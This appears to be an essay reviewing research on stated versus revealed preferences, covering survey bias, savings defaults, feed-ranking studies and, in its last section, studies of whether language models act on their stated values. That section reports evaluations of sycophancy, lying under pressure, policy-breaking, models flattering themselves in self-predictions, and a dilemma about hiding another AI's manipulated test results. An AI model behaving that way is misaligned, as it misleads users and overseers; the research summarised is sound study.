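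Here the left side is 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 and the right side is 30 / 20 = 1.5. Uneven exaggeration can therefore easily reverse the order of two nearly equal values, but it has to be very uneven to reverse the order when the real difference is large.

Even if a person exaggerates all values equally, a system that relies on the stated amounts can spend too much of the person's money. If the headphones and the wetland each cost $35, it would pay for both based on the doubled figures, although neither is worth that much to the person.

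The payment studies give limited support to the idea that people exaggerate more about things that are admired. Atozou and colleagues found almost the same median ratio of stated to actual payment for public goods (1.39) as for private ones (1.41). Of five earlier meta-analyses, three found less bias for private goods, one found more and one found no significant difference. Public goods are also a rough stand-in for admired ones. For example, people may exaggerate what they would pay for organic food, a private good, because buying it seems virtuous.

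Murphy and colleagues found that people exaggerate more when they state larger amounts. They estimate that people who say $10 really pay about $10, those who say $21.50 pay about $14, and those who say $32.50 pay about $16. This wouldn't reverse a ranking, because people who state more still pay more. The estimates are rough, since a simpler version of their model gives a ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.84 at a stated $7.18. The pattern may also be partly a statistical artifact, because a study whose participants exaggerate a lot will tend to have both a high stated amount and a high ratio.

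Variation between questions threatens rankings more than the small difference between the medians does. A tenth of the comparisons for public goods had ratios above 4.02. If someone exaggerated the value of a public good by that much and the value of a private good by the median 1.41, the public good would rank first unless the private one was really worth at least 2.85 times as much. Differences in method between studies probably explain some of this variation, so answers to one well-designed survey may vary less.

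The evidence of uneven exaggeration is better when an admired value competes with self-interest. Participants in the first FeldmanHall study said they would give up about £18.47 to protect a stranger but gave up £7.48, so they exaggerated their concern by a factor of about 2.5. Because they could only keep what they didn't spend, they also understated how much they wanted the money. This is enough to reverse the ranking of the stranger's welfare and the money, though the factor is uncertain because the question was all-or-nothing. Loomis also describes two experiments in which researchers removed hypothetical bias by asking people what others would pay. This fits the explanation that people exaggerate to look good, since guessing that others would pay little doesn't make the respondent look bad. Uneven errors have other causes too, since the older workers in the retirement study made larger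 errors about poor health than about good health.

None of this shows how often individuals' rankings reverse. In about 86% of Atozou and colleagues' observations, the stated and real amounts came from different people. A direct test would ask people how much several things, some admired and some not, are worth to them, and later have the same people pay for those things.

Until someone runs that test, a system that combines statements and behavior should allow a separate correction for each value instead of assuming that all statements are equally inflated. It should also be careful with statements that rank an admired value above the person's own comfort or money. But a large gap between statements and behavior isn't a good reason to discard what people say if the question was vague, because a more detailed question may close most of the gap.

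Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), who also commented on the mouse experiment, question whether hypothetical answers should be judged by how well they predict behavior. Bostyn and Roets agree that such answers are worth studying even when they don't predict what people do, partly because they show how people judge others. It might likewise help a system to learn what Ines approves of as well as what she will do, but it should ask about the two separately.

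A calendar system can give answers consequences more easily than most surveys can, because it can act on what people tell it. It could ask Ines whether she will help her neighbor with his fence on Tuesday at seven, rather than how much she cares about helping him. It could remind her that her report is due on Wednesday and tell her that it will decline the evening meeting if she says yes.

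## Which source people stand by on reflection

Suppose Ines puts in her calendar on Monday that she will help her neighbor at seven on Tuesday, but then stays at the office until nine. On Wednesday she might regret working late, or she might decide that she should never have promised to help. If people usually disown what they did and rarely what they said, a system has a reason to trust their statements over their behavior when the two conflict.

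### When choices depart from interests

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two often coincide, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The paper lists five conditions that make them more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits come at different times. Most of its examples come from American workplace savings plans.

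The effects are largest when people choose passively. At four companies, when employees had to sign up for the savings plan themselves, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. Employees had the same options under both rules, so an observer who used enrollment to infer how much they valued saving would mostly be measuring the company's default.

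Complexity also keeps people from choosing. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra investment funds on offer. When two firms offered a single ready-made plan to employees who had not joined, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, even though all the other options remained.

Inexperienced people make mistakes that they later avoid. New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as people who had held a card for at least four years. Workers get few such lessons about saving for retirement, since they find out only decades later whether they saved enough. Marketing can also mislead people. Fees differ by a factor of about ten among funds that track the same American share index, and Beshears and colleagues attribute customers' willingness to pay the higher fees partly to branding.

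Choices over time raise a different problem, because a person's own decisions can contradict each other. Suppose sorting out a savings plan takes an evening that costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a month later. The person has what economists call present bias, and counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. When she plans ahead, the evening is worth

−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1,

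so she decides to do it. When the evening comes, the effort is immediate, and the total is

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1,

so she puts it off. Both the plan and the delay are choices, and a system that trusts behavior still has to decide which of them to trust.

Many people say they would side with their plans over their behavior. In a survey at one company, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of that group intended to save more within two months, but almost none did. Among American smokers, 70% said they wanted to quit, and 41% had quit for at least a day in the past year before starting again. The 41% figure is better evidence, because going a day without cigarettes takes effort for a smoker.

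### Six ways to estimate interests

Beshears and colleagues describe six methods for estimating what is in someone's interest when choices may not show it.

- **Structural estimation.** The analyst fits a model of behavior that includes mistakes, then decides which parts of the model count as interests. For example, the analyst might respect a person's dislike of risk but disregard present bias. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the data don't show that present bias is a mistake. The analyst has to assume it.
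- **Active decisions.** The analyst removes the default and makes people choose. At one firm that did this, about 95% of new employees made a decision, some after repeated reminders. Enrollment fell between the rates under the two defaults, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrollment.
- **Asymptotic choice.** The analyst gives more weight to what people do after long experience.
- **Aggregated choices.** Averaging over many people cancels random errors, but it hides real differences between them. It also fails when most people err in the same direction, as when employees put too much of their savings into their own employer's stock.
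- **Self-reports.** People can say what they want and how sure they are that they chose well. In one experiment, those who picked low-fee funds were more confident in their choice than those who picked high-fee ones.
- **Informed preferences.** The analyst gives more weight to people with training in the subject and to experts without a conflict of interest.

Most of these methods still rely on choices, but ones people make under better conditions. So the savings evidence is a reason to be selective about which behavior to trust, rather than to replace behavior with statements. Beshears and colleagues think governments should give advice only when the different measures tend to agree and people are free to ignore it, and should stay out when the measures conflict. A value-learning system that followed the same rule would not change Ines's calendar until it had asked her.

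### What Twitter users wanted to see

Social media companies face this conflict on a large scale. They rank posts mainly by how likely a user is to engage with them, such as by replying or lingering, and so treat behavior as a sign of what people want to see.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Twitter, with hypotheses and an analysis plan registered in advance. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order. For each post, they answered questions about its tone and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

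Political posts in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations. Posts in the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked political posts.

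They also wanted to see the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. This difference is small enough that, if ratings followed a bell curve, a random political post from the ranked feed would still get a higher rating than one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time. When nonpolitical posts were included, users slightly preferred Twitter's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, so they didn't reject the feed as a whole.

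The study also didn't compare each user's own clicks with the same user's answers. Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, so the poor result for political posts may be partly due to how the company weighted those predictions.

A later study suggests that the kind of engagement matters a lot. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the Schwartz values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. They computed a rank correlation for each person, a within-person comparison that most questionnaire studies lack. Users' stated values correlated at 0.30 on average with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted.

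Likes and reposts also correlated with stated values, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). These results cover only 24 hours of activity by 149 people, but on this evidence much of users' behavior (following, liking and reposting) matched their stated values.

Replies may not be an exception either. Someone who cares about nature might reply to a post that mocks conservation in order to argue with it. That reply expresses the user's values, and it is a mistake to count it as a request for more such posts. Epstein and colleagues think confrontations like this could explain their results, though they haven't tested whether replying changes the ranking.

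### A feed ranked by what users say

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 posts as 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted to see less like it. They then took the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

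However, the improvement was one-sided. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. It was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users apparently didn't object much to hostility aimed at their opponents. A system that trusts stated values would follow this preference, and might show people more of what they already agree with.

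The researchers could avoid this tilt by breaking ties in users' own ratings in favor of posts without hostility, so the posts they chose were rated just as highly. They also had few posts to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. A larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that users wanted to read.

### One user with two selves

A company could make the same mistake even if it wanted only to please its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two selves who share control. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough. After each post, it wants to continue with probability q. Each post takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post. With probability p, that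 post appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to leave.

The expected number of posts in a session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where the first term counts the posts the reflective self wants and the second counts the extra ones. The expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

since each wanted post brings v − W and each extra one wastes W. If this is negative, the reflective self foresees it and doesn't open the app at all.

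Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five posts on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes its posts harder to resist.

| Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Wanted posts | Extra posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
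| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises while the user's benefit falls, until they suddenly quit. Sessions are longest, at ten posts, when p is five-sixths and the user gains nothing from visiting.

The company could also have lengthened sessions by offering posts that stay interesting for longer. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.875, the average session is again eight posts, but the net benefit is 8 instead of 2. The company can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. A strong pull also isn't always bad, because posts that are harder to resist may be more valuable to the reflective self.

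Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, so their model doesn't show that people would disown their behavior. Someone who thinks the reflective self is just needlessly critical could use the same equations and count every extra post as a pleasure. The model does show that if people are divided in this way, a longer session is not evidence that the user is happier.

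### What it costs users to steer

Users could try to teach a system what they dislike by ignoring those items when it shows them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The system is designed to maximize engagement and learns from what users open.

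Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to a user and a less tempting one is worth 10. Other users' behavior has led the system to offer the tempting kind. By refusing it, the user gives up 8 now to gain 2 on each later recommendation. In general, refusing pays only if the user looks ahead by more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

steps, where r(a) is the reward from the tempting item and r(b) the reward from the better one. Here the threshold is 10/2, or 5 steps. If the tempting item were worth 9, it would be 10 steps, so the burden is heaviest when the two items are almost equally good.

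A user who looks fewer steps ahead opens every tempting item, just like someone who really prefers such items. The system cannot tell the two apart, and the user ends up, in Shirali's words, aligned "to the algorithm's objective".

A button that takes a little effort to press can help, because it lets users signal disinterest without giving up as much of a tempting item's value. If pressing it takes 1 unit of effort and people stay twice as long with tempting items, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. This result is theoretical, and it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system correctly anticipates their strategies. But it gives designers a reason not to treat a failure to resist temptation as consent.

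### News readers whose interests were incomplete

People can also act differently from what they say without regret. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the interests that users of a mobile news app had selected with the articles they opened between January and June 2026. For 77% of 698 users, the category they opened most was among their stated interests. Shuffling the stated interests among users still gave a figure of 62%, so a user's own selections helped predict what they read, but only modestly.

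The match was much weaker across the wider range of what people read. Park compared each user's stated interests with the categories that user opened most, up to three, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The mean was 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling.

A low index doesn't always mean a conflict. Someone who lists ten interests and reads about only three has an index of 0.3, even though every article fits a stated interest. Having few clicks also lowers the index. The third of users whose reading diverged most from their stated interests had opened a median of two articles, versus eight for the third whose reading diverged least. Among users with at least five clicks, the mean index was 0.30.

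Clicks in the app also depended on what it displayed. About 65% came through headline sections, and a click recorded only that someone had opened an article, not that they had read it. A reader who listed politics and sport as interests but opened a story about a storm probably did so because the app showed them the headline. Park didn't ask users whether they regretted what they read, and it would be a mistake to assume they did. Many gaps between stated interests and behavior may exist only because the stated list was too short.

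### Why later approval can't settle the dispute

The smokers who want to quit, the employees who think they save too little and the Twitter users who reject political posts all report their disapproval in words. Frankfurt's account of disowned desires explains why people's disapproval might matter, but not how to detect it without asking them.

Later endorsement is still a statement, like Alice's new answer about toast, so using it to judge between statements and behavior assumes part of the answer. People may also disown cigarettes or angry posts to make a good impression. Their answers can also depend on when they are asked. The person with present bias would endorse the savings plan a week ahead, but when the evening came might defend putting it off. An analyst who counts only the first answer as "reflection" has already chosen which answer to trust.

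Later endorsement is more persuasive when it favors the source we wouldn't expect it to. If people think it over and stand by their behavior rather than their earlier statements, anyone who trusts considered statements has to accept the result by their own standard. Twitter's ranked feed is a weak example. Internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, and when asked, users also rated its posts slightly higher overall.

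By the same reasoning, those who trust behavior should take notice when people's choices support their statements over their habits.

### Choices made in advance

People who are willing to pay to restrict themselves provide evidence of this kind. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomized experiment that let some participants set daily time limits on their phone apps. They usually couldn't override a limit immediately. According to The Hamilton Project's policy brief on the experiment, *Digital addiction* (2026), 89% of those offered the tool used it, although nobody required or paid them to. They spent significantly less time on social media than the control group and were willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment.

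The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for about a third of social media use on average. The estimate depends on their economic model, but it suggests that a system would misjudge a large share of use if it treated all of it as wanted or all of it as a lapse.

Other choices could also be evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people return less often as their sessions get longer, since the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If more users add break reminders to their feeds while the company optimizes for engagement, that also suggests they don't want the extra time. Beshears and colleagues mention a business that lets people sign contracts with financial penalties for breaking their own plans.

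This evidence is less circular than a survey because people give something up, but it isn't completely neutral. A limit set in the morning shows what someone wanted then, and the same person might pay to remove it that night, so we still need an argument for treating the morning choice as the better guide. Repeated renewal can be part of that argument, because people who renew a restriction after living with it for months know what they are giving up and are less likely to be acting on a passing resolution.

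On Sunday, Ines's calendar could offer to lock her work account at six on Thursdays and require a day's notice to cancel. If she accepts and keeps the lock through several busy weeks, her late evenings on other days become weaker evidence that she puts achievement first. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because she might want her Thursdays free but be afraid of missing a deadline.

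## Whether language models act on the values they state

If Ines keeps renewing her Thursday lock, that is good evidence about her priorities, but it takes months to collect. Researchers can test a language model much faster because they can ask about its values thousands of times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

These studies address two easily confused questions: how far a model's choices depart from the ranking of values it states, and whether its statements contain any information about that model in particular. A model could predict its own behavior fairly well just by describing what AI assistants usually do, but its answers would then contain no information about how it differs from other models.

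### Ten models and 47 people

Huang and colleagues gave ten models and 55 people the 40-portrait version of the PVQ and questions from VALACT-15K, their multiple-choice set based on Reddit posts. They kept the answers of the 47 people who passed at least three of five attention checks. For each value, they compared the centered questionnaire score with how often respondents picked that value in the multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

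Both figures are correlations between two lists of ten group averages, one average for each value. Such a correlation can differ completely from the agreement within each person, as an invented example with two people and three values shows.

| | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person states | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| First person chooses | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Second person states | 4 | 0 | −4 |
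| Second person chooses | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of statements | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of choices | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each person's choices run opposite to their statements, a correlation of −1, yet the averages match perfectly. The 0.41 figure therefore doesn't measure how closely any participant's choices followed their own ranking.

A correlation across only ten values is also imprecise. If we treat the ten as a random sample of values, the 95% interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.30 to 0.83. We can't tell from these data whether people or models are more consistent.

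Averaging hides less about the models than about the people, because all ten models made almost the same choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that variation is noise, since participants gave the same answer only 69% of the time when the researchers repeated five questions with the options in a different order.

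The average choices of the people and the models correlated at 0.99, perhaps partly because of how the options were worded. In the question about the separated parents, one option is to use one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted about all future plans. This option presumably represents power, but someone who cares about power could still reject it as bad advice. If the options for some values are generally better advice, most respondents will pick them whatever their priorities.

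The choices were also hypothetical, so hypothetical bias could affect the answers that the study counts as behavior.

### Advice with and without reasoning

People usually ask language models for advice without giving them a list of options. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares models' stated values with the advice they write in 4,941 scenarios, using a test called VALDI. For each scenario, a model stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. It also wrote the advice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Other models then judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

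The table shows how well the statements matched the advice in 500 of the scenarios. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning lowered the score for three of the four models and raised it slightly for the other. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation, but its advice left them out. Security and universalism were more likely to carry over to the final advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training teach models to favor socially acceptable answers.

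The scores probably overstate the gap. Advice counts as neutral on any value it doesn't mention, and a few sentences can't promote every value the model said it would encourage. The scoring also penalizes values that a model nearly always endorses, because it averages over the three labels. Suppose a model states that advice should always encourage benevolence, and its own advice does so in 70% of scenarios and is neutral in the rest. The "encourage" label scores 0.82, but if the other two labels never match and so score 0, the average is only 0.27. This may be why benevolence scored close to chance even though GPT-4o often endorsed it.

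The model also reasoned without access to its stated values, so the experiment didn't test pointing out a conflict and asking again. Rakshit and colleagues did try tools that compared a model's text with the values it was supposed to express. Rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did. But the rewriting tool had an advantage, because it detected values with the researchers' own scoring method and edited the text they scored.

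### From 14th place to first

Chiu and colleagues found no agreement between stated value rankings and those revealed by choices in the two models they compared. They used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system. In one dilemma, another AI has manipulated its own test results, but shutting it down would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. The model decides whether to hide the deception in its report.

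The rank correlation between stated and revealed values was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 16 values, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 in either direction could be due to chance, so these figures don't show that the models acted against their stated rankings. But both models ranked privacy, the largest single mismatch, 14th when asked and first when their choices determined the ranking.

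Chiu and colleagues consider a model's choices a better guide to its values than its statements. Value rankings based on choices changed less across settings such as healthcare and education than stated rankings did when the question was reworded. The values behind the choices also helped predict risky behavior, including on a separate test of harmful requests. But a ranking can be consistent and still be wrong, for instance if privacy's rank in every setting is due to the values that appear alongside it.

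### Letting models answer "it depends"

The models in that comparison had to pick one of two values, even if they had no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* tested 24 models with the same values and dilemmas, but in some conditions also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends".

| When stating values | In the dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
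| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains much of this pattern. Suppose a model has a firm preference in half of the pairs of values, and its stated preference matches its choices in 90% of those pairs. In the other half it has no real preference, so a forced answer matches its choices only 50% of the time, and the overall match rate is 70%. If the model can answer "depends" on those pairs, the analyst drops them and the rate rises to 90% without any change in the model.

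In the dilemmas, the same option removed too many choices, because some models answered "depends" or "equal" almost every time. If a model does so in 95% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 choices remain for ranking 16 values, which form 120 pairs. Those choices are also unlikely to be typical, since they are the only ones in which the model took a side. A ranking built from so few choices is mostly noise, so its correlation with anything else will tend toward zero.

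A correlation of 0.7 is evidence that a model's firm statements match its forced choices, but it excludes the model's neutral answers. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about values. Excluding these answers can also distort the ranking, because the researchers ranked stated values by the share of decisive comparisons each one won. A value that wins its only decisive comparison therefore ranks above one that wins 12 out of 13.

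Studies would be more informative if they reported both how often a model takes a side and how well its statements and choices agree when it does. A neutral answer can be accurate, because privacy may matter more than honesty in one case and less in another. A model forced to give a general ranking may produce a preference that didn't exist before the question, as people sometimes do.

### Giving models their own ranking

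*Mind the Gap* also tried to make models' choices match their stated values by including each model's stated ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas. Agreement rose modestly for a few small models, such as Gemma 3 4B, but fell for many others, including the Claude models. Earlier research found that this kind of instruction improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six, so a list of 16 may be too long to help.

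The failure doesn't prove that models ignore their stated values. A ranking doesn't show how much more one value matters than another, so a model that ranks honesty above care still has to decide whether saving a patient justifies a small lie. The model may also disagree with how the researchers' table matches actions to values.

Numerical weights remove the uncertainty about amounts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four models decide whether patients were ill, based on case descriptions. The models could also defer the decision. For each case, they separately gave the probability p that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three actions are

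- diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- diagnosing no illness: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: cost of deferring.

Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a patient is ill, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for deferring. If the penalty for a missed illness is 2, declaring the patient healthy has the lowest expected penalty, at 0.2. If the penalty for a missed illness is 10, the expected penalty for declaring the patient healthy rises to 1, and the model should defer. If the model states a penalty of 10 but still declares the patient healthy, its decision is inconsistent with the penalty it stated.

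The penalties that models reported matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and on whether the researchers asked about a particular case. Penalties inferred from the decisions matched between 61% and 82%, but they had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Some models also deferred in nearly every case, which any set of penalties with a low enough penalty for deferring would match. Still, the reported penalties were wrong in a consistent direction, with all four models overstating how much more heavily they penalized a missed illness than a false alarm.

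When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings when it reasoned at length and in 25% when it reasoned very little. Precise weights seem to guide a model better than a list of values, but not reliably enough for a user to assume the model has adopted them.

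Games with payoffs show a related mismatch. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers about their preferences to predict their play in the final round of several games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff.

### Whether the answers are about the model

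A model's statements may match its behavior without drawing on any information specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine evaluations of behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking policies. They ran the evaluations on nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning.

The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct exam answer after a user disagreed, separately for each subject. The model also predicted these rates, and the evaluation calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behavior across subjects. This correlation shows whether a model's predictions are higher where it is more likely to misbehave, but not whether they are right on average. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, which counts as a correlation of zero.

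The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has knowledge of its own tendencies, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than these generic answers do.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
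| Model's answer about itself, given its past results | 0.19 |
| A separate model's answer, given the same past results | 0.28 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The generic question scored 0.28 and the question about the model itself scored 0.24, a difference too small to show that the generic question is better. But the 0.24 is not evidence of self-knowledge, since a model can do as well without considering its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with the behavior of every model, and the answers fit its own behavior at 0.27 and other models' behavior at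 0.25.

A null result means little when all models behave alike, because there is almost nothing specific to each model to know. Models did behave alike in an evaluation of which exam subjects they find hard, but they differed much more in two evaluations of how often agents break a policy. In those two, models that saw the test items predicted their own behavior better than answers to the generic question did, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 compared with −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves predicted the same behavior with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21, so even this advantage doesn't look like self-knowledge.

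Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. When a high rate of a behavior would be harmful, models working from descriptions predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Similarly, economists removed hypothetical bias by asking people what others would pay. Asking models about others also seems to avoid the flattering bias, and it doesn't make their answers less accurate.

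Larger and newer models were no better at describing themselves, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small improvement. Training four models on records of their own behavior improved some of their predictions. But the training also changed their behavior, so a model could describe how it behaved before the training.

Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models to predict rates rather than state values. When they presented each choice as a conflict between values and asked which the model would favor, the correlation was still only 0.09. This is strong evidence against relying on a model's statement that it would never do something. It is weaker evidence about preferences between outcomes or causes, which other researchers have found to be more predictive.

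### Where stated preferences predict behavior

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models to compare 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rank correlation between a model's preferences and its advice ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

The high correlations may show only that models answer similar questions similarly, since "Which do you prefer?" is close to "Which should I donate to?", and the second question came with an acknowledgment that the decision was subjective. Refusals are better evidence because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

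Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The study found no effect on longer tasks that required tools.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models write better when the work would serve an outcome they prefer. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Their choices were coherent enough that a single ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if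 the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The judges could detect a difference in effort. When the researchers added an instruction to do well, the work won 76.8% of comparisons. Models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause. So consequences can affect the quality of a model's work, but its ranking of ordinary outcomes didn't. The ranking can still be meaningful, since a human translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both.

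Language models' answers to specific questions predict their behavior better than their answers to broad ones, as is true of people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models either about broad personality traits or about particular acts, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game. The models then did the relevant task in the same conversation. Answers about broad traits barely predicted behavior. Answers about particular acts correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average in tasks involving risk, honesty and sycophancy, which is within the range found for people.

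But when the questions and the task are in the same conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and act in line with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put them in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior largely disappeared for sycophancy, though some of it remained for honesty. A developer who asks a model about its conduct before release needs the answers to hold in later conversations, so the test with separate conversations is the relevant one.

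These studies lack the comparison that Blandfort and Pawar made. If most models prefer the same recipients, one model's ranking will also predict another's advice, so a high correlation between a model's ranking and its own advice won't show that the ranking describes that model in particular.

Even values inferred from a model's behavior don't always predict what it will do in new situations. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranked values by how strongly models expressed them in answers to user questions. These rankings only sometimes predicted behavior elsewhere. A system that ignores what a model states and relies on its past choices can therefore also go wrong when the situation changes.

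### Choosing a task and then doing it

Many of these studies infer a model's "revealed" values from choices that have no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then asked what an imaginary self-driving car should do if swerving would kill one person, or two. Small changes in the scenario often changed the answer. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone can accept one death to save five people but not two deaths.

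*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and offers an alternative. The researchers had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The tasks included sorting lists, answering questions from Quora and doing professional work from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional work early, but they didn't tell the models this before they chose.

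Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative and required the same amount of writing. The difference was larger in more capable models. Models also strongly preferred questions that the researchers had designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. The researchers estimated that models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

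This last result is an example of a preference that a questionnaire could miss. A model might put honesty near the top of its stated values and give honest answers when it has to, yet avoid the questions where honesty is unwelcome. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to state their values, so their experiment can't measure the gap between the models' stated values and their choices. It is also unclear whether a longer or duller task is a burden to a model. The researchers avoid this question by defining a preference as a stable tendency to choose one thing over another.

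The models also had similar preferences, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two models' preferences for types of questions. This fits the finding that models' descriptions of themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general, because a generic answer will often be right if models prefer similar things.

### What carries over to people

Answer options affect measurements of people's values too. A survey that makes Ines choose between privacy and security will record a preference even if she has none, and her later choices will seem to contradict it. A system should let her answer "it depends" and record how often she does.

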